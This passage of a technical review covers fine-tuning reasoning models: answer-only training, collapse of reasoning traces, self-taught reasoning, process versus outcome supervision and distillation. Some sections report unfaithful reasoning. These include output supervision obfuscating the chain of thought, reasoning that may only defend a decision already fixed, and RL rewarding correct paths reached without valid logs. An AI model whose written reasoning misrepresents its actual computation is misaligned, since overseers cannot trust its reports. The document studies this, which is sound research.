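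Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why Ren and colleagues saw scores fall and then recover during SFT on long reasoning. The parallel is loose because Ren and colleagues repeated the same demonstrations, while the theory compares models trained on different amounts of demonstrated reasoning.

### The shortcut that teacher forcing opens

Training on a long reply can still amount to answer-only training if the reply's hardest decision comes first. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a path-finding task. Several arms lead out from a central point, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the centre and the goal, and has to write the path from the centre outwards. The easy method is to trace the path back from the goal.

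Teacher forcing makes most of the reply easy to predict, because the model is given the correct previous point and can look up the next one in the list of connections. It learns this quickly, and those tokens then contribute almost nothing to further training. Only the first move requires knowing which arm leads to the goal. Working that out takes a whole chain of hidden steps, and the model gets only one token of feedback on them.

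The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which gives about 50 per cent accuracy with two arms and 20 per cent with five. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), they failed even with only two arms of length five. When the researchers made a model start along a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, which confirms that it had learned the lookup.

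This differs from compounding error because the model goes wrong at the first decision. Hiding the earlier points during training removes the shortcut, and this let the models learn the task on some of the easier graphs. On most graphs, though, they could no longer fit even the training data.

Models did much better when they were trained to write the path backwards. Each point from the goal back to the start follows from the one before, and even models trained from scratch learned to solve the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the reversed path as the chain of thought that the original demonstrations left out. The model needs that reasoning before it can choose the first move correctly.

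## What happens when a reasoning model is fine-tuned on answers alone

A reasoning model writes its reasoning in a separate block, between opening and closing markers, and then gives its reply. But most data for adapting a model to a particular job contains only prompts and replies, because having people write out reasoning is expensive and many commercial models show only their final answers. A developer who fine-tunes a reasoning model on such data has to decide what to put in the reasoning block.

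### Four ways to format the data

The simplest choice is to leave out the reasoning block, so the reply starts with the answer. Another is to include an empty block before the answer.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in one set of weights, and the empty block already marks the non-thinking mode. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models learned both modes through SFT on a mixture of replies with reasoning and replies with an empty block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that this applied to the largest models, and that the smaller ones learned both modes from them. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that, to switch reasoning off, the template inserts the empty block itself and the model continues with the reply.

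Write $\varnothing$ for the empty block and $a$ for the answer. If the loss covers both, it is

$$-\log p(\varnothing \mid x) \;-\; \log p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$$

The first term rewards the model for closing the reasoning block immediately. If the model gives the closing marker a probability of 0.001 right after the opening one, the loss on that marker is 6.9 nats and the gradient on its score is −0.999, close to the limit of −1. Every demonstration contains the same two markers, so they all push the model in the same direction, whatever the question.

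A mask can remove that term. SWIFT's *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to a training library, recommends this for developers who want to keep a model's reasoning. Qwen's *ms swift* also suggests adding a no-thinking flag to each prompt. The model then learns to answer directly when the flag is present, which Qwen3 already does.

The masked loss still trains the model only on answers that follow an empty reasoning block, but in use the model will answer after some reasoning $r$. To train $p(a \mid x, r)$ directly, a developer can sample the model's own reasoning, keep it in the demonstration as context and apply the loss only to the answer.

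| Format | Reply tokens in the loss | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No block | Answer | Starting the reply with the answer |
| Empty block | Block and answer | Closing the block at once, then answering |
| Empty block, masked | Answer | Answering well after an empty block |
| Model's own reasoning, masked | Answer | Answering well after that reasoning |

### Why a mask does not protect the reasoning

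A mask determines which tokens are targets, but it doesn't limit which predictions change, because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning. Under Ren's account of learning dynamics, an update on one example affects another to the extent that the network treats the two as similar. An answer to a chemistry question after an empty reasoning block follows the same prompt as the first line of reasoning about that question and uses much the same vocabulary. If the demonstrated replies all begin by naming the correct option, the model may also become more likely to begin its reasoning that way, where it used to start by working through the problem.

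*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar side effect in RL, where training on outputs alone can change the content of the reasoning.

After answer-only training, a model may stop writing reasoning, write worse reasoning, or write reasoning that has less influence on its answer. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these effects, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

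### When the reasoning disappears

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured whether a model's output contained any reasoning. They counted the reasoning as valid if the reasoning block was complete, contained some text and could be separated from the answer, even if the reasoning was incorrect or didn't influence the answer. They call the loss of valid reasoning during fine-tuning "reasoning-trace collapse".

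The study used LoRA to fine-tune four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. The training replies explain the answer before stating it but have no reasoning block. Each test used 256 questions, and the results are averages of two training runs.

On new chemistry questions, valid reasoning fell from 73 per cent of replies to 0 in both Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, whether the demonstrations had an empty reasoning block or no block. Over the same training, accuracy rose from 29 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent for Nemotron-7B to between 50 and 57 per cent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this loss. With empty blocks, Qwen3-8B was down to about 10 per cent valid reasoning after only 1,600 demonstrations, less than one pass through the data.

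Accuracy rose partly because the models finished their reasoning more often. Before training, each model failed to finish its reasoning in 27 per cent of its chemistry replies, so those replies contained no answer to mark. When Qwen3-8B did finish, it was right 40 per cent of the time.

Qwen3-8B trained with empty blocks also reasoned less on GSM8K, although the training data contained no school mathematics. The share of replies with valid reasoning fell from 98 to 60 per cent, and accuracy fell from 95 to 80 per cent. Among the replies that still had valid reasoning, 98 per cent were correct. GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, rated 94 of 100 reasoning traces correct before training and 92 of 100 afterwards. The model therefore reasoned less often on these problems, but not noticeably worse when it did.

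Most of the lost accuracy on GSM8K, though, came from replies that broke off before the reasoning ended, rather than from replies with an empty reasoning block. They made up 18 per cent of replies, while 22 per cent had an empty block. A reply that breaks off contains no final answer, so for overall accuracy to reach 80 per cent, about 93 per cent of the replies with an empty block must have been right. Those replies could still work through the problem in the visible text, as the chemistry demonstrations had done.

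The effect depended on the subject. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B still reasoned in 92 per cent of its replies to programming problems. When Twist and colleagues instead trained it on mathematics with empty blocks, valid reasoning disappeared on GSM8K but largely survived in programming. Training on programming did the most harm to reasoning about programming. Ren's account would predict this if the network treats questions on the same subject as similar.

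Losing the reasoning may not matter for every task. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) describes Qwen3 models that no longer used their thinking mode after being fine-tuned to assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Before fine-tuning, thinking did not improve the models' accuracy, often lowered it, and made each answer more than 100 times slower.

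### What masks and teachers preserve

Twist and colleagues also tried masking the empty block out of the loss, either alone or together with the prompt. For comparison, they had GPT-5-mini write reasoning for the demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of replies with valid reasoning at the end of training.

| Model and test | Before | Empty block | No block | Block masked | Block and prompt masked | Teacher's reasoning |
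|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 73 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 98 | 60 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 73 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 82 | 98 |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 57 | 71 | 0 | 62 | 54 | 98 |
| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 94 | 100 | 59 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 84 | 62 | 59 | 62 | 71 | 24 |
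| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 100 | 80 | 45 | 69 | 53 | 22 |

A model's default format is not necessarily the safest. Qwen3-8B's template inserts an empty reasoning block, which did more damage on GSM8K than leaving the block out. The other three templates leave it out, which was the worse choice for Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. One possible but untested explanation for the Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B results is that demonstrations are most harmful when they strengthen a way of skipping reasoning that the model already has. Qwen3-8B had learned to answer directly after an empty block, and Llama-R1-8B left the block out of 43 per cent of its chemistry replies before this training.

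Masking worked well for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, but with some loss of accuracy in chemistry, where Qwen3-8B ended at 43 to 45 per cent with a mask and 54 per cent without one. Unfinished replies again account for the difference. When the masked models completed their reasoning, they were right 53 or 54 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent before training. The loss function covered only answers that followed an empty block, yet answers that followed real reasoning also improved. Shared weights can evidently carry useful changes into the reasoning mode as well as harmful ones.

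Training on GPT-5-mini's reasoning kept nearly all replies valid in three of the models, but Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96 to 21 per cent. In the training run that Twist and colleagues examined, Olmo ended 79 per cent of its GSM8K replies without closing the reasoning block. None of these replies had reached the length limit, and the teacher's reasoning always closed properly. The researchers suggest that the RL in Olmo's original training may have interacted badly with the later SFT, but their experiments don't test this.

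The teacher saw the correct answer before writing its reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning written this way tends to justify the answer instead of deriving it, and that training a model on its own reasoning of this kind sharply lowered accuracy. This alone can't explain Olmo's failure, because the other three models learned from the same traces without breaking off.

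### Worse reasoning and suppressed reasoning

A model can keep producing valid reasoning blocks while its accuracy falls, so counting the blocks can miss the decline. After training on GPT-5-mini's reasoning, Llama-R1-8B produced a valid block for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 86 to 68 per cent. When only the block was masked, it also reasoned every time and scored 72 per cent.

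A model that stops reasoning after fine-tuning on answers alone may still be able to reason. To distinguish a lost ability from an unused one, Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, measured accuracy twice, once when the model was free to skip its reasoning and once when the reply already began with the opening reasoning marker. Sheikh calls the second measure forced accuracy.

Sheikh first trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base with LoRA on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version saw 4,480 solutions once each, and another saw 579 solutions about eight times each. When the reasoning block was opened for them, both versions solved about 95 per cent of new problems. Sheikh then trained each adapter for 20 more updates, at three times the earlier learning rate, on programming puzzles that came with answers but no reasoning. In the same test, the version that had seen each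 solution once stayed at 95 per cent, but the other fell to 22.5 per cent and often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself.

The answer-only training had suppressed the model's mathematical reasoning without erasing it, since five updates on new worked solutions restored nearly all of the lost performance. Twenty updates on reasoning that contained almost no mathematics did the same.

Avoiding repeated solutions is not a reliable safeguard. When Sheikh merged each adapter into the model's weights and trained a new adapter on the same puzzles, forced accuracy fell to 13 per cent even for the version that had been trained on each solution only once.

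Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions whose answers included no reasoning. Accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent, and the average reply shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. The researchers interpret this as a collapse in the depth of reasoning. The average length could also have fallen because some replies had no reasoning or broke off early, as Twist and colleagues saw with the same model.

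The paper's alternative is self-distillation. Here too the teacher is given the demonstrated answer, as a hint, but it scores reasoning generated by a student that hasn't been given it. Accuracy rose to 43.7 per cent, and replies averaged 4,180 tokens. The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT.

### Learning when to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak now, for example to correct an error, or stay silent. The loss covered only the decision token. They then tested the model with its reasoning switched back on.

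The main measure is macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of the right moments that a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the scores for speaking and for staying silent, so the rarer decision counts as much as the common one. The published error rates imply that the assistant should have spoken at 38 of the 400 test moments. The following counts are based on that figure.

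| Model and mode | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, direct | 0.096 | 37 | 358 |
| Before training, after reasoning | 0.536 | 16 | 84 |
| After training, direct | 0.620 | 35 | 100 |
| After training, after reasoning | 0.367 | 29 | 226 |

Before training, the direct policy was useless and nearly always spoke. Training made it the best of the four policies, but the trained model did worse in reasoning mode than it had before. Prompting it to reason, or starting the reasoning for it, lowered its scores further.

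The fall from 0.536 to 0.367 overstates how much the model's judgement worsened. Before training, when the model reasoned first, it spoke at 42 per cent of the right moments and 23 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 19 points. After training, it spoke at 76 and 62 per cent, a gap of 14. Most of the change is that the model spoke more often, and with only 38 right moments, the gap could have narrowed by chance. The experiment shows that training on direct decisions also changed the decisions the model made after reasoning, even though it was never trained in that mode, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning itself got worse.

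Fine-tuning on answers alone did not cause the same harm in a larger model, Qwen3-30B. Its macro-F1 after reasoning rose from 0.494 to 0.562, although it still scored higher (0.713) when it decided directly.

To protect the reasoning, Mendi and Bent also tried the fourth format in the earlier table. They sampled Qwen3-8B's own reasoning, kept the cases that led to the right decision, and applied the loss only to the decision. The model still reasoned in about 99 per cent of its replies, but its decisions did not improve.

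The filter explains why. If the model confidently makes the wrong decision about a conversation, none of its samples passes, so the training set has no demonstration for the case that most needs one. When a sample does pass, the model usually gives the right decision a probability close to 1 by the end of its reasoning, so training on that sample changes little. Mendi and Bent chose not to show the model the right decision and ask for matching reasoning, because that would have produced a justification written after the fact. RL did no better, and it also gets no signal when all eight samples make the same wrong decision.

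The masked version scored lower than the untrained model. When half the demonstrations called for speaking, macro-F1 fell to 0.357 because the model spoke too often, although it still ranked moments about as well as before. The paper attributes the drop to speaking being more common in the training data than in real use. This mismatch accounts for much of the drop but can't explain all of it, since macro-F1 was only 0.455 even when a realistic 13 per cent of demonstrations called for speaking.

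### Whether the reasoning still affects the answer

Reasoning can be sensible without being faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) studied this in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, before open reasoning models were common. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote out steps when prompted to. They fine-tuned the models on medical and common-sense questions without any steps, but included the worked solutions for GSM8K because answers alone had not improved accuracy.

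The study measured both accuracy after reasoning and faithfulness. Accuracy often fell, especially in the small Llama model. When asked about a man with a painful eye, one fine-tuned version repeated his symptoms in step after step and called them serious.

To test whether reasoning was faithful, Lobo and colleagues cut it short, replaced its later steps with filler, or reworded them, and then asked for the answer again. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the missing steps probably had little influence on it. Llama's answers stayed the same after cuts more often once it had been fine-tuned on medical exam or common-sense questions, which suggests its reasoning had become less faithful. GPT-4 changed little, but many of its steps had seemed to make no difference to its answers even before fine-tuning.

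These tests can make poor reasoning look unfaithful. A step that only repeats the patient's symptoms adds no information, so removing it is unlikely to change the answer. The tests can also make reasoning look more influential than it is. When Mendi and Bent replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, more decisions changed than when they cut the reasoning short. Disturbing the format was enough to push the model back towards always speaking. After allowing for this, they found the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable influence.

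Mendi and Bent also trained simple classifiers to predict the decision from the network's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier scored 0.66 before the untrained model began to reason, barely more than the 0.63 scored using only the text of the conversation. By the end of the reasoning it scored 0.98. In the model trained on direct decisions, a classifier scored 0.997 before the model had written anything. This measurement was taken with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show whether the choice stays fixed when the model reasons first. If it does, the model might only be using its reasoning to defend a choice it had already made.

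## What a model learns from copying written reasoning

Demonstrations can contain the reasoning as well as the answer. With $r$ for the written reasoning and $a$ for the answer, the loss on one demonstration is

$$-\log p(r \mid x) \;-\; \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

If the reasoning takes 200 tokens and the answer takes two, about 99 per cent of the terms in the loss come from the reasoning. These terms train the model to write the demonstrator's steps, whether or not it calculates in the way those steps describe.

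Suppose a demonstration contains "3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12". A model could predict the 12 by multiplying 6 by 2, by recalling a similar problem, or by working out the answer from the question before it writes anything. As in answer-only training, methods that give the 12 the same probability have the same loss on it.

The steps can still affect the calculation, because the model reads them when it predicts the next token. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as a store that carries the state of a calculation from one pass through the network to the next, and argues that their meaning in English may be a poor guide to what they store.

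### Reasoning that the model writes itself

The cheapest source of written reasoning steps is the model about to be trained. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) put ten worked examples in the prompt of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model attempted every training question, and the team fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the attempts that ended in the right answer. The improved model then attempted the questions again, and the team repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. This method is rejection sampling followed by SFT, in repeated rounds.

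A question that the model never gets right contributes nothing to this loop. For those questions, the team used a method they called rationalization, in which they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint.

On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0 per cent after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR raised the score to 68.8 per cent without rationalization and 72.5 per cent with it. The higher score nearly matched that of a GPT-3 model 30 times as large, trained on answers alone. Without rationalization, STaR scored only 60.9 per cent when the fine-tuning prompts contained no worked examples.

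The filter checks the answer but not the steps, which is a serious weakness on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the untrained model knew the answer to some questions and guessed evenly on the others. A score of 36.6 per cent would then mean that it knew about 21 per cent of the answers and guessed another 16 per cent correctly, so more than 40 per cent of the reasoning that passed the filter would have ended in a lucky guess. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and that on addition problems the written steps gradually became meaningless.

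They also asked 20 people to rank explanations of correct answers. The raters tended to prefer STaR's explanations to the untrained model's, and preferred them much more strongly to those written by crowdworkers. These rankings measure how convincing readers find an explanation, and a false explanation can also be convincing.

### Human solutions against the model's own

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. Process supervision gives feedback or demonstrations for the individual steps, while outcome supervision ignores the steps and depends only on the final answer. The team used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

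For process supervision, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the human-written solutions that come with the problems. For outcome supervision, they used STaR's loop. They first prompted the model with five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and fine-tuned it on all the solutions with the right final answer. Both models therefore learned by copying complete written solutions, but the solutions differed in who had written them and what had been checked.

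For each test problem, the trained model generated 96 solutions, and a vote among them decided the final answer. The outcome-supervised model got 23.5 per cent of the answers wrong and the process-supervised model 22.3 per cent, so the human solutions made almost no difference to the final-answer error rate. Human solutions take far more work to produce than final answers, because a solution is hundreds of tokens long and a final answer is only one to four.

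People then checked the steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each model. They found at least one mistake in 19.8 per cent of the outcome-supervised model's solutions and 11.4 per cent of the other model's. One faulty solution was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly multiplied 6 by 2, but explained the 2 by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

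The ranges in the table show how far the raters disagreed. The lower figure counts only mistakes that both raters found, and the upper figure counts mistakes that at least one found. Where the table mentions a reward model, it scored the 96 solutions to help select the final one.

| Training | Selection of the solution | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty steps behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
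| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Process | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Process | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Outcome, with a reward model choosing the demonstrations | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |

The first two ranges overlap a great deal. Both raters found a mistake in about 16 of the outcome-supervised model's 200 solutions and about 10 of the other's, a difference that chance could easily produce. At least one rater found a mistake in about 63 and 36 solutions respectively, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Human solutions probably led to sounder steps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

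The last row is the most surprising. An outcome reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the right answer, without anyone marking the steps. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcomes it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than calculating the answer. When this reward model selected which of the language model's own solutions to train on, faulty steps fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. Feedback on outcomes alone can therefore produce fairly sound steps, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a false step seldom leads to a right answer.

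Process supervision didn't help the models with unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from another collection, every model got between 60 and 70 per cent wrong, and error rates showed no visible pattern by type of supervision.

### Whether each step needs its own feedback

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under standard assumptions, RL from outcomes is statistically no harder than RL from feedback on each step, provided the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. This holds even though a model that fails after 50 steps gets no information from the outcome about which step was at fault. They suggest that the gaps seen in practice between the two kinds of feedback come from the algorithms.

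Their paper also shows how to derive feedback on steps from outcomes. A developer can sample many continuations from just before a step and from just after it, then compare how often they succeed. If 40 per cent reach the right answer from before the step and 70 per cent from after it, the step scores +0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that this difference, called the advantage, can serve as an ideal reward for the step, whichever policy generates the continuations.

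This is consistent with the theory of Joshi and colleagues, in which a learner that sees only answers may need far more examples. An RL learner still sees its own written steps and lacks only a separate score for each. The theorem is also about how much reward the model earns. If only right answers earn reward, a policy that reaches them through false steps can be optimal. The theorem therefore fits the similar final-answer error rates that Uesato and colleagues measured, but it doesn't apply to the faulty steps.

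### Copying a stronger model

By 2025 most developers who wanted a small reasoning model took the third route, distillation, which trains the small model to copy a larger one's reasoning. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning with SFT and no RL. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 800,000 examples and solved 51 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024.

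Others soon managed with much less data. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples of R1's reasoning, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7 to 56.7 per cent, or from 5 problems to 17. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same model on only 1,000 examples, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, and it solved 50 per cent of the AIME problems. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they appended the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised the score to 57 per cent.

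A thousand examples seem far too few to teach a model competition mathematics, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability was already latent in the pretrained weights. One of Li and colleagues' experiments supports this conclusion. They let student models attempt each problem many times before fine-tuning and counted the best attempt. Fine-tuning helped about as much as allowing 2 to 16 attempts, and the students that seldom succeeded in eight attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, gained little from fine-tuning.

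The case is weaker for models that start with less ability. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 examples, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 4.7 to 37.0 per cent. Their own 7-billion-parameter model, OpenThinker3, kept improving on many tests up to about a million examples. It solved 53 per cent of AIME 2025, compared with 8 per cent before training. Perhaps a capable model needs only a short course of SFT to use methods it already knows, while a weaker one also has to learn the methods.

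### Choosing the teacher and checking its answers

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such a dataset. In most, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changed one choice at a time. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher across twelve tests than QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, but models fine-tuned on QwQ-32B's reasoning did better than those fine-tuned on R1's. With mathematics questions, for example, their averages over eight tests were 44.2 and 41.6 per cent.

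Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that, in experiments with small models, the benefit of copying a teacher's reasoning depended more on how well the teacher's writing fitted the student's existing tendencies than on the teacher's strength.

Checking the teacher's answers hardly mattered. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of discarding doubtful solutions, and none clearly beat training on everything. In their earlier OpenThoughts dataset, keeping only verified solutions had raised a 32-billion-parameter student's average score from 62.1 to 64.5 per cent but lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's from 45.0 to 41.9 per cent. Hou and colleagues found that solutions with wrong answers could improve a student, because most of the steps in those solutions were sound.

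Checking the teacher's explanations before training can help when the teacher is often wrong. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter student learned from R1 to classify opinions of the US Supreme Court as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 itself got 73.9 per cent right. A student that copied only the R1 explanations that agreed with expert labels got 82.8 per cent right. Filtering by a majority vote among five of R1's attempts worked almost as well, at 81.9 per cent. The same voting effect made the chess models better than their demonstrators, though there it occurred during sampling instead of before training.

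### Removing the second thoughts

Long reasoning written by a model is full of hesitation, such as "wait", expressions of doubt about a result, and switches to another method and back. Guha and colleagues removed these passages from 12,000 training examples to test whether a student model needs them. The student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3 per cent, and on three of them, including AIME 2024, it scored lower than before fine-tuning.

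But the edit also shortened the average reasoning from 11,593 tokens to 328, removing 97 per cent of the text along with the second thoughts. In another experiment, the researchers left the text alone and discarded every example with more than 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The average score fell to 34.2 per cent, even though the remaining examples still contained second thoughts. But there were also fewer examples, and they probably came from easier problems.

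Li and colleagues removed much less, deleting only the sentences that contained words such as "wait" or "but". The student's average over four mathematics tests fell from 66.3 to 63.0 per cent, still above the 56.7 per cent it scored before training. Together, the two studies suggest that words like these matter little and that a student needs much of the working around them.

### Reasoning with the wrong content

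Li and colleagues then damaged the demonstrations in other ways. They started from 4,618 correct responses by an early version of QwQ-32B, each with a long passage of reasoning followed by a tidy final solution. They deleted, shuffled or replaced steps only in the reasoning. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Demonstrations | Student's average (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7 |
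| Correct | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70 per cent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that student models learn from the structure of the reasoning and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Some students copied structure even where it made no sense. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92 per cent of replies opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, a reply might include a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

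The digit experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. If 70 per cent of digits are replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 37 per cent of the time and each wrong one 7 per cent of the time. A student that learns these shares perfectly still gives the correct digit the highest probability, and will write it if it samples at a low temperature, so the noisy demonstrations did not train it to do false arithmetic. Once every digit is random, all digits are equally likely, so the student can't state an answer.

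Differences of three or four points in the table may also be due to chance, since two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems. The harm from steps that don't follow from one another is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

### Mazes with somebody else's solution

An experiment with mazes seems to show the reverse, that even reasoning about a different problem can help. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a program can check every step of the reasoning. The model receives a description of a maze on a 30 by 30 grid and has to write a path from the start to the goal. The reasoning before the path is a log of A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore, always picks the one with the shortest estimated route from start to goal through it, and adds that square's neighbours to the list.

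The team trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch rather than fine-tuning them, but used the same loss. Each network was trained on 500,000 mazes of one type. One version learned from paths alone, one from correct logs and paths, and one from correct paths with logs from other mazes.

| Training data | Correct paths (%) | Valid logs among correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | – |
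| Correct logs | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Logs from other mazes | 83.3 | 0.0 |

The network trained on irrelevant logs never wrote a valid log, but it found slightly more paths than the network trained on correct ones. The gap was larger on another type of maze, with loops and open spaces. A network trained on correct logs for those mazes found 56.2 per cent of the paths, and one trained on swapped logs found 89.1 per cent.

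RL that rewarded correct paths raised the first of these figures from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The reward did not favour valid logs, and the network evidently learned to do better without them.

An irrelevant log may help because the extra tokens give the network more computation, whatever they contain, as with a scratchpad. Correct logs may also make the path too easy to predict in training. The network learns to copy the path from the log, and one mistake in a log of several thousand tokens can then ruin the result. With a log from another maze, the network has to work out the path from the maze itself. This second explanation is a guess, but it fits another of the team's findings. When only some of the logs came from other mazes, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share approached 100 per cent. A mix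 would hurt because the network can't consistently copy from the log or consistently ignore it.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, steps from other problems left the student worse than before training. That student was a pretrained model that already used its written steps to do mathematics, and about 4,600 examples would hardly be enough to teach it to solve competition problems without those steps. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report that fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on mazes gave largely the same results as training from scratch, so the difference may lie in the task or the number of examples. Neither experiment supports the simple view that a model improves because it learns to carry out the steps it copies.

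### Format or reasoning

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on worked mathematics and attributed most of the improvement to matching the expected format. More data brought diminishing returns and did not fundamentally change how the models reasoned.

Learning the answer format can explain much of a base model's gain if the model previously failed to present answers in a form that a marking program could read. This explanation is less plausible for a student model like Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already present answers well enough to score 84.8 per cent on MATH500 and which gained mostly on the hardest problems.

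Distillation also changes the network's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes internal features that are active when a distilled model writes words such as "Wait" or "Therefore". Switching them off made the model much less likely to write those words, but hardly affected the base model. The student has therefore learned some internal mechanism that helps determine when it writes "Wait". It does not necessarily check anything after writing the word, since the students trained on shuffled steps show that a model can learn to write "Wait" without learning to check its work.

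The length of the written reasoning provides similar evidence. The student that Li and colleagues trained on correct reasoning wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH500 and about 16,000 on the much harder AIME 2024, as if it had learned to work longer on harder problems. In the maze experiment, the logs were also longer for harder searches when the mazes were of the type used in training. On unfamiliar mazes, length was no longer related to difficulty, and the network often wrote until it ran out of space.

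### Dead ends that the demonstrations leave out

Like Pomerleau's recordings of a competent driver, textbook solutions contain no recoveries from mistakes, because their authors remove the false starts before publication. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats reasoning as a search for a path through a graph. It proves that a model trained by SFT on the shortest paths to the goal, which contain no wrong turns, fails to learn how to backtrack efficiently. A model trained by RLVR, which is RL with a reward that a program can check, does learn this when rewarded only for reaching the goal.

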